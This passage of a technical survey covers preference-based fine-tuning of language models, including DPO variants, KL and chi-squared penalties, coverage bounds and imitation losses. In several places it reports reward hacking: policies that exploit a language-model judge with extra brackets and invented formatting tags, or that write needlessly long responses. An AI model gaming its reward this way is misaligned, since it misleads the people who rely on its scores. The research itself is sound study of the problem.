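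New labels can score the policy's new responses, whereas a fixed reward model only extrapolates from old labels. The literature uses "online" for both situations. Song and colleagues count PPO with a fixed reward model as online because the policy generates new responses, while Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, count it as offline because no human judges those responses.

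### Optimising a fixed reward model

Song and colleagues compare PPO-style training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ replaces the reward model's score. Both start from the same stored comparisons and get no new labels. The analysis assumes that the true reward is bounded and that the learned reward is accurate, on average, on responses from the reference model.

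DPO then needs all-policy coverage. Song and colleagues prove this with an example that has three possible responses, of which the reference model generates only two. Suppose the implied reward is 0.05 points too low on both of those, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Each then gets $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, of its ideal probability, and the missing 39% goes to the third response. This error can't be detected from the comparisons, because lowering both rewards by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the reference model gives the third response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence won't be infinite, but a large share of the probability can still go to responses the reference model rarely generates.

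PPO-style training computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, which would expose the leak. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$ at the optimum, because no gain in score could offset a larger penalty. The data then has to cover only policies within that bound. The guaranteed upper bound on the gap from the best policy is proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the data and $C$ is the largest density ratio among those policies. The factor is $C$ rather than $\sqrt{C}$ because the proof compares pairs of responses, and each response contributes its own ratio.

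The result explains why online sampling can help even without new labels, but it does not make a fixed reward model safe. With scores between −1 and 1 and the $\beta$ of 0.02 used for InstructGPT, the KL limit is 100 nats. The earlier example of rare gibberish had a density ratio of ten million with a KL of only 0.15. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large even when the KL is bounded, and they conjecture that the KL penalty is too weak for single-policy coverage to suffice. Earlier work showed that single-policy coverage can suffice with pessimism, which means lowering the reward where it is uncertain, but the algorithm requires too much computation for language models.

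Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds an explicit KL penalty to DPO. At each step, it computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored comparisons, then samples responses from the current policy to estimate and penalise the KL from the reference model. These samples need no labels or reward model.

On the Reddit summarisation task, HyPO raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The KL fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. The win rates are better evidence than the KL, which is expected to fall because the loss penalises it. PPO did better than HyPO on this task. In general chat, DPO lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2.0,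 another chat test, HyPO's length-corrected win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO.

### Collecting labels during training

Xiong and colleagues analyse what changes when people can judge new responses. Their theory assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. They first consider training without new labels, where they use pessimism, subtracting more from the estimated reward of responses whose features are rare in the comparisons. The resulting policy is competitive with any policy whose average features the data cover. If the deduction measures uncertainty relative to the reference policy, one version of the method is guaranteed to do no worse than that policy, however poor the coverage. The deduction has no exact formula for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it, for example by training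 five reward models and subtracting a multiple of their variance.

With new labels, training proceeds in rounds in which labellers compare responses from the main policy, the current best, with responses from a partner policy. If the stored comparisons are diverse enough, the partner can be the reference model. Otherwise the partner should produce responses whose reward is uncertain, but differ from the main policy only as far as the information gained justifies. This exploration removes the need for stored data with good coverage. The number of labels grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the permitted gap from the best policy, so halving the gap takes four times as many labels.

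Their experiments help separate the effect of new responses from that of new labels. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was used in place of the labellers, and the policy had 3 billion parameters. DPO on 77,000 stored comparisons reached a gold reward of 2.15. Three rounds that used 25,000 of those comparisons and 52,000 new ones reached 2.67.

Another method reached 2.59 with no new labels. It trained a reward model on the stored comparisons and used it to select among newly generated responses in stages. Stages are necessary because a single step would reject almost every response. If an average response scores one point below the best and the KL coefficient is 0.1, rejection sampling from the starting model accepts only about one response in 22,000. With eleven steps, the acceptance rate is more than a third at each step.

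New responses scored by a fixed reward model therefore accounted for 0.44 of the 0.52-point gain over DPO. In GPT-4's judgements on 100 familiar prompts, the method with new labels had a win rate of 65% against DPO and the staged method 57%, counting ties as half a win. On unfamiliar prompts the rates were similar, at 59% and 60%. The method with new labels also produced answers about 10% longer. New labels may matter more after stronger optimisation, since Gao and colleagues found that a fixed reward model fails once the policy has moved far enough.

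### What stored comparisons add

In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ask how much a stored set of comparisons can reduce the number of new labels needed. Their algorithm, HPO, shares its full name with HyPO but is a different method. In each round, it collects a label for a new pair of responses and trains with the DPO loss on both new and stored pairs. An extra term lowers the probability of responses from a comparison policy, which encourages the policy being trained to try other responses.

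Bose and colleagues prove that, for problems with $d$ features, any purely offline or purely online method has a worst-case gap of at least order $\sqrt{d^2/n}$ after $n$ comparisons. HPO's gap after $T$ new labels is at most of order $\sqrt{d \cdot d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, where $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions in feature space that the stored data cover poorly. If 25 of 100 directions are poorly covered, HPO needs about a quarter as many new labels as it would with no useful stored data. Comparisons between mediocre responses can also give a precise estimate of a feature's weight, so HPO doesn't need stored examples from the optimal policy.

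HPO's bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, which the two lower bounds lack. The theorem therefore shows that HPO has an advantage in how the gap grows with the number of features, but not that it does better in any particular training run. In the only experiment, a toy problem with 500 possible responses and simulated labels, HPO came closer to the best policy than the purely online and purely offline methods did with the same total number of comparisons.

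Tan and Xu prove a similar result for hybrid reinforcement learning, in which a learner combines stored experience with its own. Their algorithm simply puts the stored data into its memory before training starts, and then explores optimistically, trying whatever could plausibly turn out best. Leaving out factors common to both terms, the total reward it loses over $N_{\text{on}}$ online attempts is at most of order

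$$\sqrt{c_{\text{off}}\,\frac{N_{\text{on}}^2}{N_{\text{off}}}} + \sqrt{c_{\text{on}}\,N_{\text{on}}}$$

where $N_{\text{off}}$ is the number of stored attempts. To derive the bound, divide all situations and actions into two parts. Then $c_{\text{off}}$ measures how well the data cover one part, and $c_{\text{on}}$ measures how hard the other is to explore. The bound holds for every possible division, so the best one applies even though the algorithm doesn't know it. Bad data cannot make the guarantee collapse, because the first part can always be empty.

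In a small forestry simulation, a learner given stored data from a poor policy devoted more of its exploration to situations the data covered poorly than a purely online learner did. However, Tan and Xu assume that the learner observes the true reward of everything it tries, much as in training with a verifiable reward. With a learned reward model, exploring the gaps in the data would lead the learner to where the model's scores are least reliable.

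### Coverage that improves during training

Most of these results treat coverage as fixed, but Kim and colleagues study how it changes with the policy. They analyse a version of DPO in which the current policy generates each new batch of response pairs and a perfectly accurate labeller judges them. Every update that brings the policy closer to its target also makes the next batch more informative about that target.

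Offline learning needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy's parameters. The on-policy method needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the distance between the starting policy and the target. With $C = 1000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 10 million comparisons offline and 250,000 on-policy, ignoring constants. Both methods need about $C$ comparisons initially. If an informative response has probability 0.001, a thousand pairs will contain it about twice.

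The assumption that the labeller is accurate is crucial. Kim and colleagues note that with an inexact labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences. If a fixed reward model did the labelling, the policy would therefore learn the reward model's errors more efficiently.

They also propose a way to avoid the initial overhead. Half of each batch comes from the policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed before training so that the features of its responses vary as widely as possible. In theory, two rounds are then enough, though the distribution has to be calculated separately for each prompt. Demonstrations are chosen for quality rather than variety, so even a good set may be poor for learning what distinguishes good responses from bad.

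*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that the expected loss at temperature zero, when the policy always gives its top-ranked response, falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This holds for a fixed class of models and comparisons sampled from the reference model. The result seems to contradict the claim that offline learning needs many comparisons, but choosing the right response only requires getting the ranking right, while Kim and colleagues require the policy's whole distribution to be accurate. The exponential rate also depends on the class of models, so we cannot infer from it how many comparisons a large reward model would need.

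### Demonstrations as a limit on exploration

In all of these results, the stored data are comparisons or rewarded attempts. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) starts from expert demonstrations instead. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, trains a policy to imitate the expert, then draws a boundary around that policy that should contain the expert's policy with high probability. It explores only inside the boundary, using new preference labels to find the best policy there. The boundary's radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. As the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the reward lost during a fixed period of online learning approaches zero.

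BRIDGE lost less reward than pure imitation or pure preference learning in four simulated tasks, including a robot arm and a walking robot. Its guarantee would be hard to apply to text, because it assumes that everything the expert does has probability at least $\gamma_{\min}$. Part of the bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n\gamma_{\min}}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. For the 40-token summary with probability $10^{-12}$, bringing that factor down to 1 would take about a trillion demonstrations.

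The proof also assumes that the expert is optimal. In the Reddit experiments, the trained policy outperformed the human writers, so a tight boundary around the writers' policy might have excluded the better one. Macuglia and colleagues warn of the same danger when the boundary's radius is too small, but a radius that is too large leaves too much to explore.

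## Penalising distance from a model trained on the demonstrations

BRIDGE excludes policies that fall outside a boundary around the expert's estimated policy. A KL penalty towards the fine-tuned model discourages departures from that model without ruling out any response completely. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses how much demonstrations help when they enter online training only through this penalty.

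### Cloning the expert and staying near the clone

The method follows the standard pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations produces a clone of the expert. People compare pairs of the clone's responses, and a reward model learns from their comparisons. The policy then trains against the reward model, with a KL penalty for diverging from the clone.

The clone is therefore both the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the source of the reward model's training data, so one penalty limits both kinds of drift, as in the pipeline that Ackermann and colleagues analysed. The penalty keeps the policy near the demonstrations only to the extent that the clone imitates them well.

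The analysis begins with a tabular setting, where situations and actions are few enough to count. Let $N(s)$ be the number of times the demonstrations reach situation $s$, $N(s,a)$ the number of times the expert then takes action $a$, and $A$ the number of possible actions. The clone is

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + 1}{N(s) + A}$$

Suppose a summary can open in four ways, and six of eight demonstrations open with a fact and the other two with a question. The clone then gives the fact opening a probability of 7/12 (58%), the question opening 3/12 (25%), and each of the two unused openings 1/12 (8%). With 80 demonstrations in the same proportions, the unused openings drop to 1.2% each. In a situation that no demonstration covers, all four openings get 25%, so the penalty favours none of them.

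Adding 1 to each count keeps every probability above zero, so the penalty can't be infinite. But the formula would be useless for text, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token that experts chose ten times out of ten would get a probability of only 0.011%.

### What a good clone guarantees

With $S$ situations, $T$ steps and $N_E$ demonstrations, the paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

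$$\text{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{6SAT\,\log(2e^4N_E)\,\log(12TN_E^2/\delta) + 18AT}{N_E}$$

Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound falls as $1/N_E$, and no method can improve on that rate. The constants are loose, though. With 10 situations, 4 actions, 5 steps and 95% confidence, 10,000 demonstrations give a bound of 43 nats. That is only slightly below the 46 nats that the clone's formula alone guarantees, because it never gives an action a probability below 1/10,004. Reducing the bound to 0.1 nats takes about 10 million demonstrations.

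A clone close to the expert leads to a good final policy by a short argument. Suppose the expert's average reward is within $\varepsilon_E$ of the best possible, and training solves the penalised problem to within $\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$. The expert's own policy is one candidate solution, and its penalised score is its reward minus $\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_E \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$. The trained policy's penalised score is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ below that. Since the penalty is never negative, its actual reward is at least as high as its penalised score. The gap from the best policy is therefore at most

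$$\varepsilon_E + \varepsilon_{\text{RL}} + \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If the KL is 0.5, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 adds 0.1 to the gap. If ten times as many demonstrations cut the KL to 0.05, the coefficient can rise to 2 at the same cost. A stronger penalty makes the online problem easier, since the number of attempts it needs is proportional to $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$ for a target gap of $\varepsilon$. Putting the two together, the number of online attempts is, up to logarithms, of order

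$$\frac{T^6S^3A^2}{N_E\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the number of online attempts needed. The same rate holds with a reward model learned from preferences, given enough comparisons and demonstrations. The proof needs neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient because the policy stays close to the clone that supplied the comparisons.

The expert has to be nearly optimal, within $\varepsilon/15$ in the preference version, whereas the trained policies in the Reddit experiments beat the human writers. Treating every partial text as its own situation would make $S$ enormous. A second version replaces $S$ and $A$ with a number of features $d$, but assumes that rewards, transitions and the logarithms of the expert's probabilities (up to normalisation) are linear in known features. The online attempts are also used largely to learn how the environment responds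 to actions, but for a language model this is already known, because the next situation is always the text so far plus the new token.

The reward also helps only in a narrow range of cases. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the number of demonstrations the theorem requires is already enough for the clone to reach a gap of order $\varepsilon$, and the paper notes that further training would not improve on it. The reward helps when the expert is variable and slightly suboptimal, because imitation alone then guarantees only a gap of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is roughly 0.1 instead of 0.01.

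### The optimal policy under the penalty

The theorem treats the penalised problem as something to solve, but its solution has an exact formula. For each prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives

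$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. A response with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under $\pi^*$, and each extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$.

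Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of 0.001 and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5, while every other response scores 1. Its odds under the optimal policy are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\,e^{4/\beta}$$

The bad response gets about 5% of the probability at $\beta = 1$ and about 75% at $\beta = 0.5$, because halving the coefficient multiplies its odds by $e^4$, or about 55. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, an error of only 0.1 points multiplies a response's odds by about 148. Actual runs probably stop well short of this optimum, which would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works much like early stopping.

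The same formula applies when the high score is correct, so a coefficient large enough to suppress the response mistakenly scored 5 also suppresses a rare response that deserves a 5.

### When the clone is falsely certain

The penalty also depends on the reference model giving sensible probabilities in every situation the policy reaches. The tabular clone spreads its probability evenly in situations without demonstrations, but a neural network may not. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) found that clones of robot controllers become overconfident in such situations.

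These controllers draw continuous actions, such as joint movements, from a normal distribution. If the policy has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the clone has mean $\mu_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$, the KL divergence is

$$\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

If a policy has variance 0.01 and its mean is 0.2 away from the clone's, the KL is 2 when the clone's variance is also 0.01 and about 247 when the clone's variance is 0.0001.

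Maximum likelihood fits the clone's variance only where there are demonstrations. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere. To isolate the effect of the variance, Rudner and colleagues gave a clone a fixed mean that earned 60% of the best possible reward and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.001. As the variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients grew, and learning became slower and less stable.

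Setting a minimum variance prevents the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the clone's action in places where that action is poor. In a second test on the door task, all the clones had the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time. When the clones' variances came from ordinary neural networks or ensembles, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time, even though no variance fell below about 0.01. When the variances came from a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the policies succeeded close to 100% of the time. With the Gaussian process, one demonstration also worked as well as 15 on a simulated running robot. However, each round of training on 15,000 data points took 47 seconds instead of 12.

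The simulator supplied the true reward in these tasks, so the failures came from the reference policy and not from reward over-optimisation. Language models should avoid the worst of the explosion, because their penalty depends on the logarithm of a token's probability. If the reference model gives a token a probability of one in a million, the token adds at most 13.8 nats to the penalty, which lowers the reward by at most 0.28 points at a coefficient of 0.02. Pretraining also covers far more text than the demonstrations do.

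The pull towards bad actions is more likely to carry over to language models. Suppose the policy opens its summary of the beach post with "My girlfriend and I" and then corrects itself by adding that the poster has never been on a date. If the reference model puts nearly all its probability on continuing the story about the girlfriend, it gives this correction a low probability, so the penalty discourages it. Rudner and colleagues did not test language models, so how often this happens in practice is an open question. Their remedy would also be hard to transfer, because a Gaussian process needs a measure of similarity between situations, which is harder to define for texts than for joint angles.

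### Penalising large probability ratios more heavily

Even with a perfect clone, the exponential in the optimum lets one wrong score take over. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, conclude that the KL penalty is too weak, and add a penalty on the $\chi^2$ divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

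The mixed penalty grows with the ratio of probabilities, whereas the KL penalty grows only with its logarithm. If rewards span a range of $R$, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, compared with about $1 + R/\beta$ under the mixed penalty. With $R = 4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the limit is roughly 3,000 under the KL penalty and 9 under the mixed penalty. The bad response in the earlier example would get 0.7% of the probability under the mixed penalty, instead of 75% under the KL penalty.

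A rare response that deserved its high score would also get only 0.7%. Huang and colleagues accept this, because data that hardly cover a response cannot show whether its score is right. In their example with four responses, a safe response has reference probability 50% and true reward 0.5. Two rare responses have probability 0.5% each, with true rewards of 1 and 0, and the remaining response has a reward of 0. With 100 comparisons, there is about a one in seven chance that neither rare response appears, and the reward model may then swap their scores.

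At a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy under the KL penalty then puts 60% of its probability on the worthless response, compared with 3% under the mixed penalty. A larger coefficient would protect the KL policy from this error but keep it too close to the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove, in a more elaborate version of the example, that no coefficient gives DPO a good balance between these two problems. Adding a supervised term on the reference model's own responses does not help in that version.

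Their practical method, $\chi$PO, changes one line of DPO, replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries, and GPT-4o judged the results against a baseline:

| Penalty coefficient | Passes through the data | $\chi$PO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
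| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. A weak penalty or a long run does much less damage with $\chi$PO than with DPO. Part of this advantage comes from stronger regularisation, since the same coefficient held the $\chi$PO policy closer to the reference model. Both methods trained on stored comparisons, so the experiment does not test the penalty in online training with a separate reward model.

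### Penalising tokens outside the reward model's data

Both penalties measure distance from the reference model, but the reward model's accuracy depends on its own training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalises departures from that data directly. The method adds a second output to the reward model and trains this output to predict the next token of the responses in the comparison data. A token is "supported" if the predicted distribution, $\mu$, gives it a probability above zero. A network's probabilities are never exactly zero, so any practical version needs a cut-off.

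During PPO, the value model learns to assign the lowest possible value after an unsupported token and learns values after supported tokens by the usual rule. In theory, training then converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens, however far that policy is from the starting model. A KL penalty, by contrast, penalises changes to the policy even where the reward model is reliable.

To check whether unsupported tokens predict errors, Dai and colleagues paired responses from online training with responses from the starting model. The proxy reward model agreed with a larger gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. Responses with unsupported tokens became more common as training went on, so other changes in the text may account for some of the difference.

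The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, learned proxies with 0.8 to 2.7 billion, and a policy with 7 billion. With the new method, the proxy and gold scores rose together at all three proxy sizes. Most of the alternatives, including a KL penalty and two ensembles of reward models, still led to over-optimisation. The new method also kept the gold score rising at larger distances from the starting model than KL penalties, which did so only close to it.

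The method assumes that the reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data. It would block a high-scoring string of gibberish, but it wouldn't block apologies that the reward model had learned to overrate, because the data would support every token of them. It also keeps the policy close to the demonstrations only if the compared responses resemble them.

### Letting the reference model move

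PPO already holds the policy near two models: the current policy $\pi_t$, through clipping, and the initial one, $\pi_0$, through the KL penalty. As these two drift apart, fewer policies are close to both. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, replace the two restraints with a single weighted penalty:

$$\beta\Big(\alpha\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)\Big)$$

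This equals a KL penalty towards a blend of the two models, up to a constant, and its optimum is proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\,e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage. Their algorithm, DAR, samples responses from the current policy and does supervised training on them, with the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

A response counts for more if it scored well, and for less if the policy already makes it much more probable than the initial model did.

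The blend changes with the policy, so the long-run restraint is weaker than $\beta$ suggests. If every update reached its optimum and the differences between advantages stayed the same, repeated updates would converge to the ordinary KL optimum with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. With the values 0.1 and 0.05 from the paper's ablation experiments, this coefficient is 0.005. When He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, the policy began to exploit the reward, writing needlessly long responses, 8% of which never ended properly.

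The results depended strongly on the kind of reward. With one language model as the annotator and another as the final judge, DAR beat the initial policy 92.4% of the time on average over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. With a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR raised the average MT-Bench score from 8.33 to 8.54, compared with 8.43 for GRPO. DAR also used a different training loss, so adding the combined penalty to PPO isolates the penalty's effect better. This raised PPO's win rate over the initial policy from 80.9% to 88.4%, again with a language model as judge.

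Periodically resetting the reference model to the current policy has a similar effect in larger steps. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that $i$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with coefficient $\beta/i$. In the earlier example, two rounds at $\beta = 1$ would raise the probability of the bad response from 0.1% to 5% and then to 75%.

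In the paper's experiments, however, resets did better than any fixed penalty tested. On the Reddit task, with learned proxy and gold reward models, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with resets beat the reference summaries in 78.1% of comparisons, against 62.2% with a fixed reference model. The gain was smaller for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, at 76.4% against 68.5%, and resets made no real difference for one 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two approaches have the same optima in theory, so the advantage must come from the path training takes.

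### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

The paper's explanation is based on the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the model's weights. After each reset, the gradient was large at first and shrank once the reward levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. The paper suggests this happens because true quality varies smoothly between similar responses, so a sharp peak in the score is probably an error. A policy that settles on a broad plateau is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

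Gradient regularisation pursues this directly, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. At each update, the algorithm computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two shows how to adjust the update so that the gradient shrinks. The method needs no reference model.

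The paper compares it with a KL penalty under three kinds of reward. The first row below gives win rates against reference answers to general instructions, and the others give accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems:

| Reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based check, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
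| Rule-based check, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty lowered accuracy when a rule checked the answers, but it prevented a collapse when a judge scored them. Without the penalty, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%, and policies trained without it exploited the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Findings about the KL penalty under verifiable rewards therefore don't carry over to rewards that a policy can exploit.

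The supporting proofs assume continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which fits text exactly. As the paper acknowledges, gradient regularisation could also favour a broad plateau where the reward model's scores are wrong. Such a plateau might arise if the reward model gave every apology an extra point. Because the method drops the reference model, it also does not stop the policy from drifting away from the demonstrations if the reward model doesn't reward what makes them good.

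### When the demonstrations also supply the reward

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the KL penalty useful for training agents that operate phones and websites. At each step, the agent earns a reward if its action matches the one in a stored demonstration. A matching action is reliably correct, but a different action may also be valid, so the reward is only partly verifiable. Success on the stored steps may therefore poorly predict whether the agent can finish a live task.

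Let $M$ be the average probability of the demonstrated action on the stored screens, and $\eta$ the average probability of other valid actions. $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the agent reaches a screen and how often that screen appears in the data. Yang and colleagues prove that the agent completes a task of $T$ steps with probability at least

$$1 - T\,C\,(1 - M - \eta)$$

For a ten-step task with $M = 0.95$ and $\eta = 0.03$, this guarantees 80% success when $C = 1$, 60% when $C = 2$, and nothing when $C = 5$, although the offline score is the same in all three cases.

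A KL penalty towards the model fine-tuned on the demonstrations limits both unseen quantities, $\eta$ and $C$. If the KL is at most 0.02 on every screen, $\eta$ can exceed the reference model's average probability of choosing an action other than the demonstrated one by no more than 0.1. The limit on $C$ is too loose to be informative. If the rarest screen makes up one in 10,000 of the data, the limit allows $C$ to grow by up to 20,000 on a ten-step task.

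Yang and colleagues report experiments in which a moderate KL penalty made offline scores a better predictor of live success. Their full recipe improved a 4-billion-parameter model by 15.6% and an 8-billion-parameter model by 12.2% on AndroidWorld, a test of phone tasks. These gains cannot be attributed to the penalty alone, because the recipe also included new reasoning data, extra weight on action tokens during supervised fine-tuning and smaller updates after mismatches.

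## Adding an imitation loss to the training objective

An imitation loss brings the demonstrations themselves into online training, instead of only a model fine-tuned on them. The policy maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the objective of supervised fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At each update, the training program scores a batch of new responses and computes the usual PPO or GRPO gradient. It then draws a batch of demonstrations, computes the gradient of their log-probability, and adds the two gradients. The two batches can use different prompts, so the method works even if experts answered only some of the prompts. A KL penalty can stay in the first term.

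If the policy gives a demonstrated token probability $p$, the imitation loss pushes up that token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to $1-p$. A token with probability near zero gets almost the full push, and one with probability 0.99 gets a hundredth of it. The imitation loss is computed only on the demonstrations, so it affects the policy's own responses only because the policy uses the same weights for both.

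### Losing good responses and gaining bad ones

Like supervised fine-tuning, the imitation term limits the forward KL from the experts, whereas the usual penalty limits a reverse KL. Suppose experts summarise the beach post in three ways. They lead with the date 49.5% of the time, lead with the request for tips 49.5% of the time, and wrongly mention a girlfriend 1% of the time. Here are three policies, with both divergences measured from the experts:

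| Policy's probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The first policy has almost stopped writing a summary that experts write half the time, so its forward KL is large. The second writes the false summary ten times as often as the experts do, but its forward KL is close to zero. Half of the third policy's summaries are false, yet its forward KL is less than half that of the first. The reverse KL is larger for the third policy than for the first. An imitation loss therefore penalises a policy heavily for losing demonstrated behaviour and only lightly for adding undemonstrated behaviour.

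The earlier example of a bad response that the reward model mistakenly scores 5, while every other response scores 1, shows how weak that resistance can be. If the demonstrations never include the bad response and the policy gives it probability $p$, the objective is, up to a constant,

$$(1-p) + 5p + \lambda \log(1-p)$$

For $\lambda$ below 4, the maximum is at $1-p = \lambda/4$. The bad response gets 75% of the probability when $\lambda = 1$ and 97.5% when $\lambda = 0.1$. This share doesn't depend on the response's probability under the reference model, so gibberish would get as much as a plausible mistake.

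Still, the demonstrated responses keep 2.5% of the probability at $\lambda = 0.1$. With only a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference probability of 0.001 for the bad response, they would keep a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. Online training could hardly recover from that, because it reinforces only the responses it samples.

The KL penalty and the imitation loss also complement each other. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ alone leaves the bad response with 75% of the probability, and so does an imitation loss with $\lambda = 1$ alone. Together, they leave it with 20%.

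### Games and robots

Learning systems for games and robots used imitation losses before language models did, with rewards that came from the game or a simulator. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained a network to play Atari games by estimating $Q(s,a)$, the total future score from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. They added a supervised loss on human play:

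$$\max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the human took, and $\ell$ is zero for $a_E$ and a fixed margin for every other action. The loss is zero only when the estimated value of the human's action exceeds that of every other action by at least the margin. If the human's action has an estimated value of 2, the best alternative has 2.5, and the margin is 1, the loss is 1.5.

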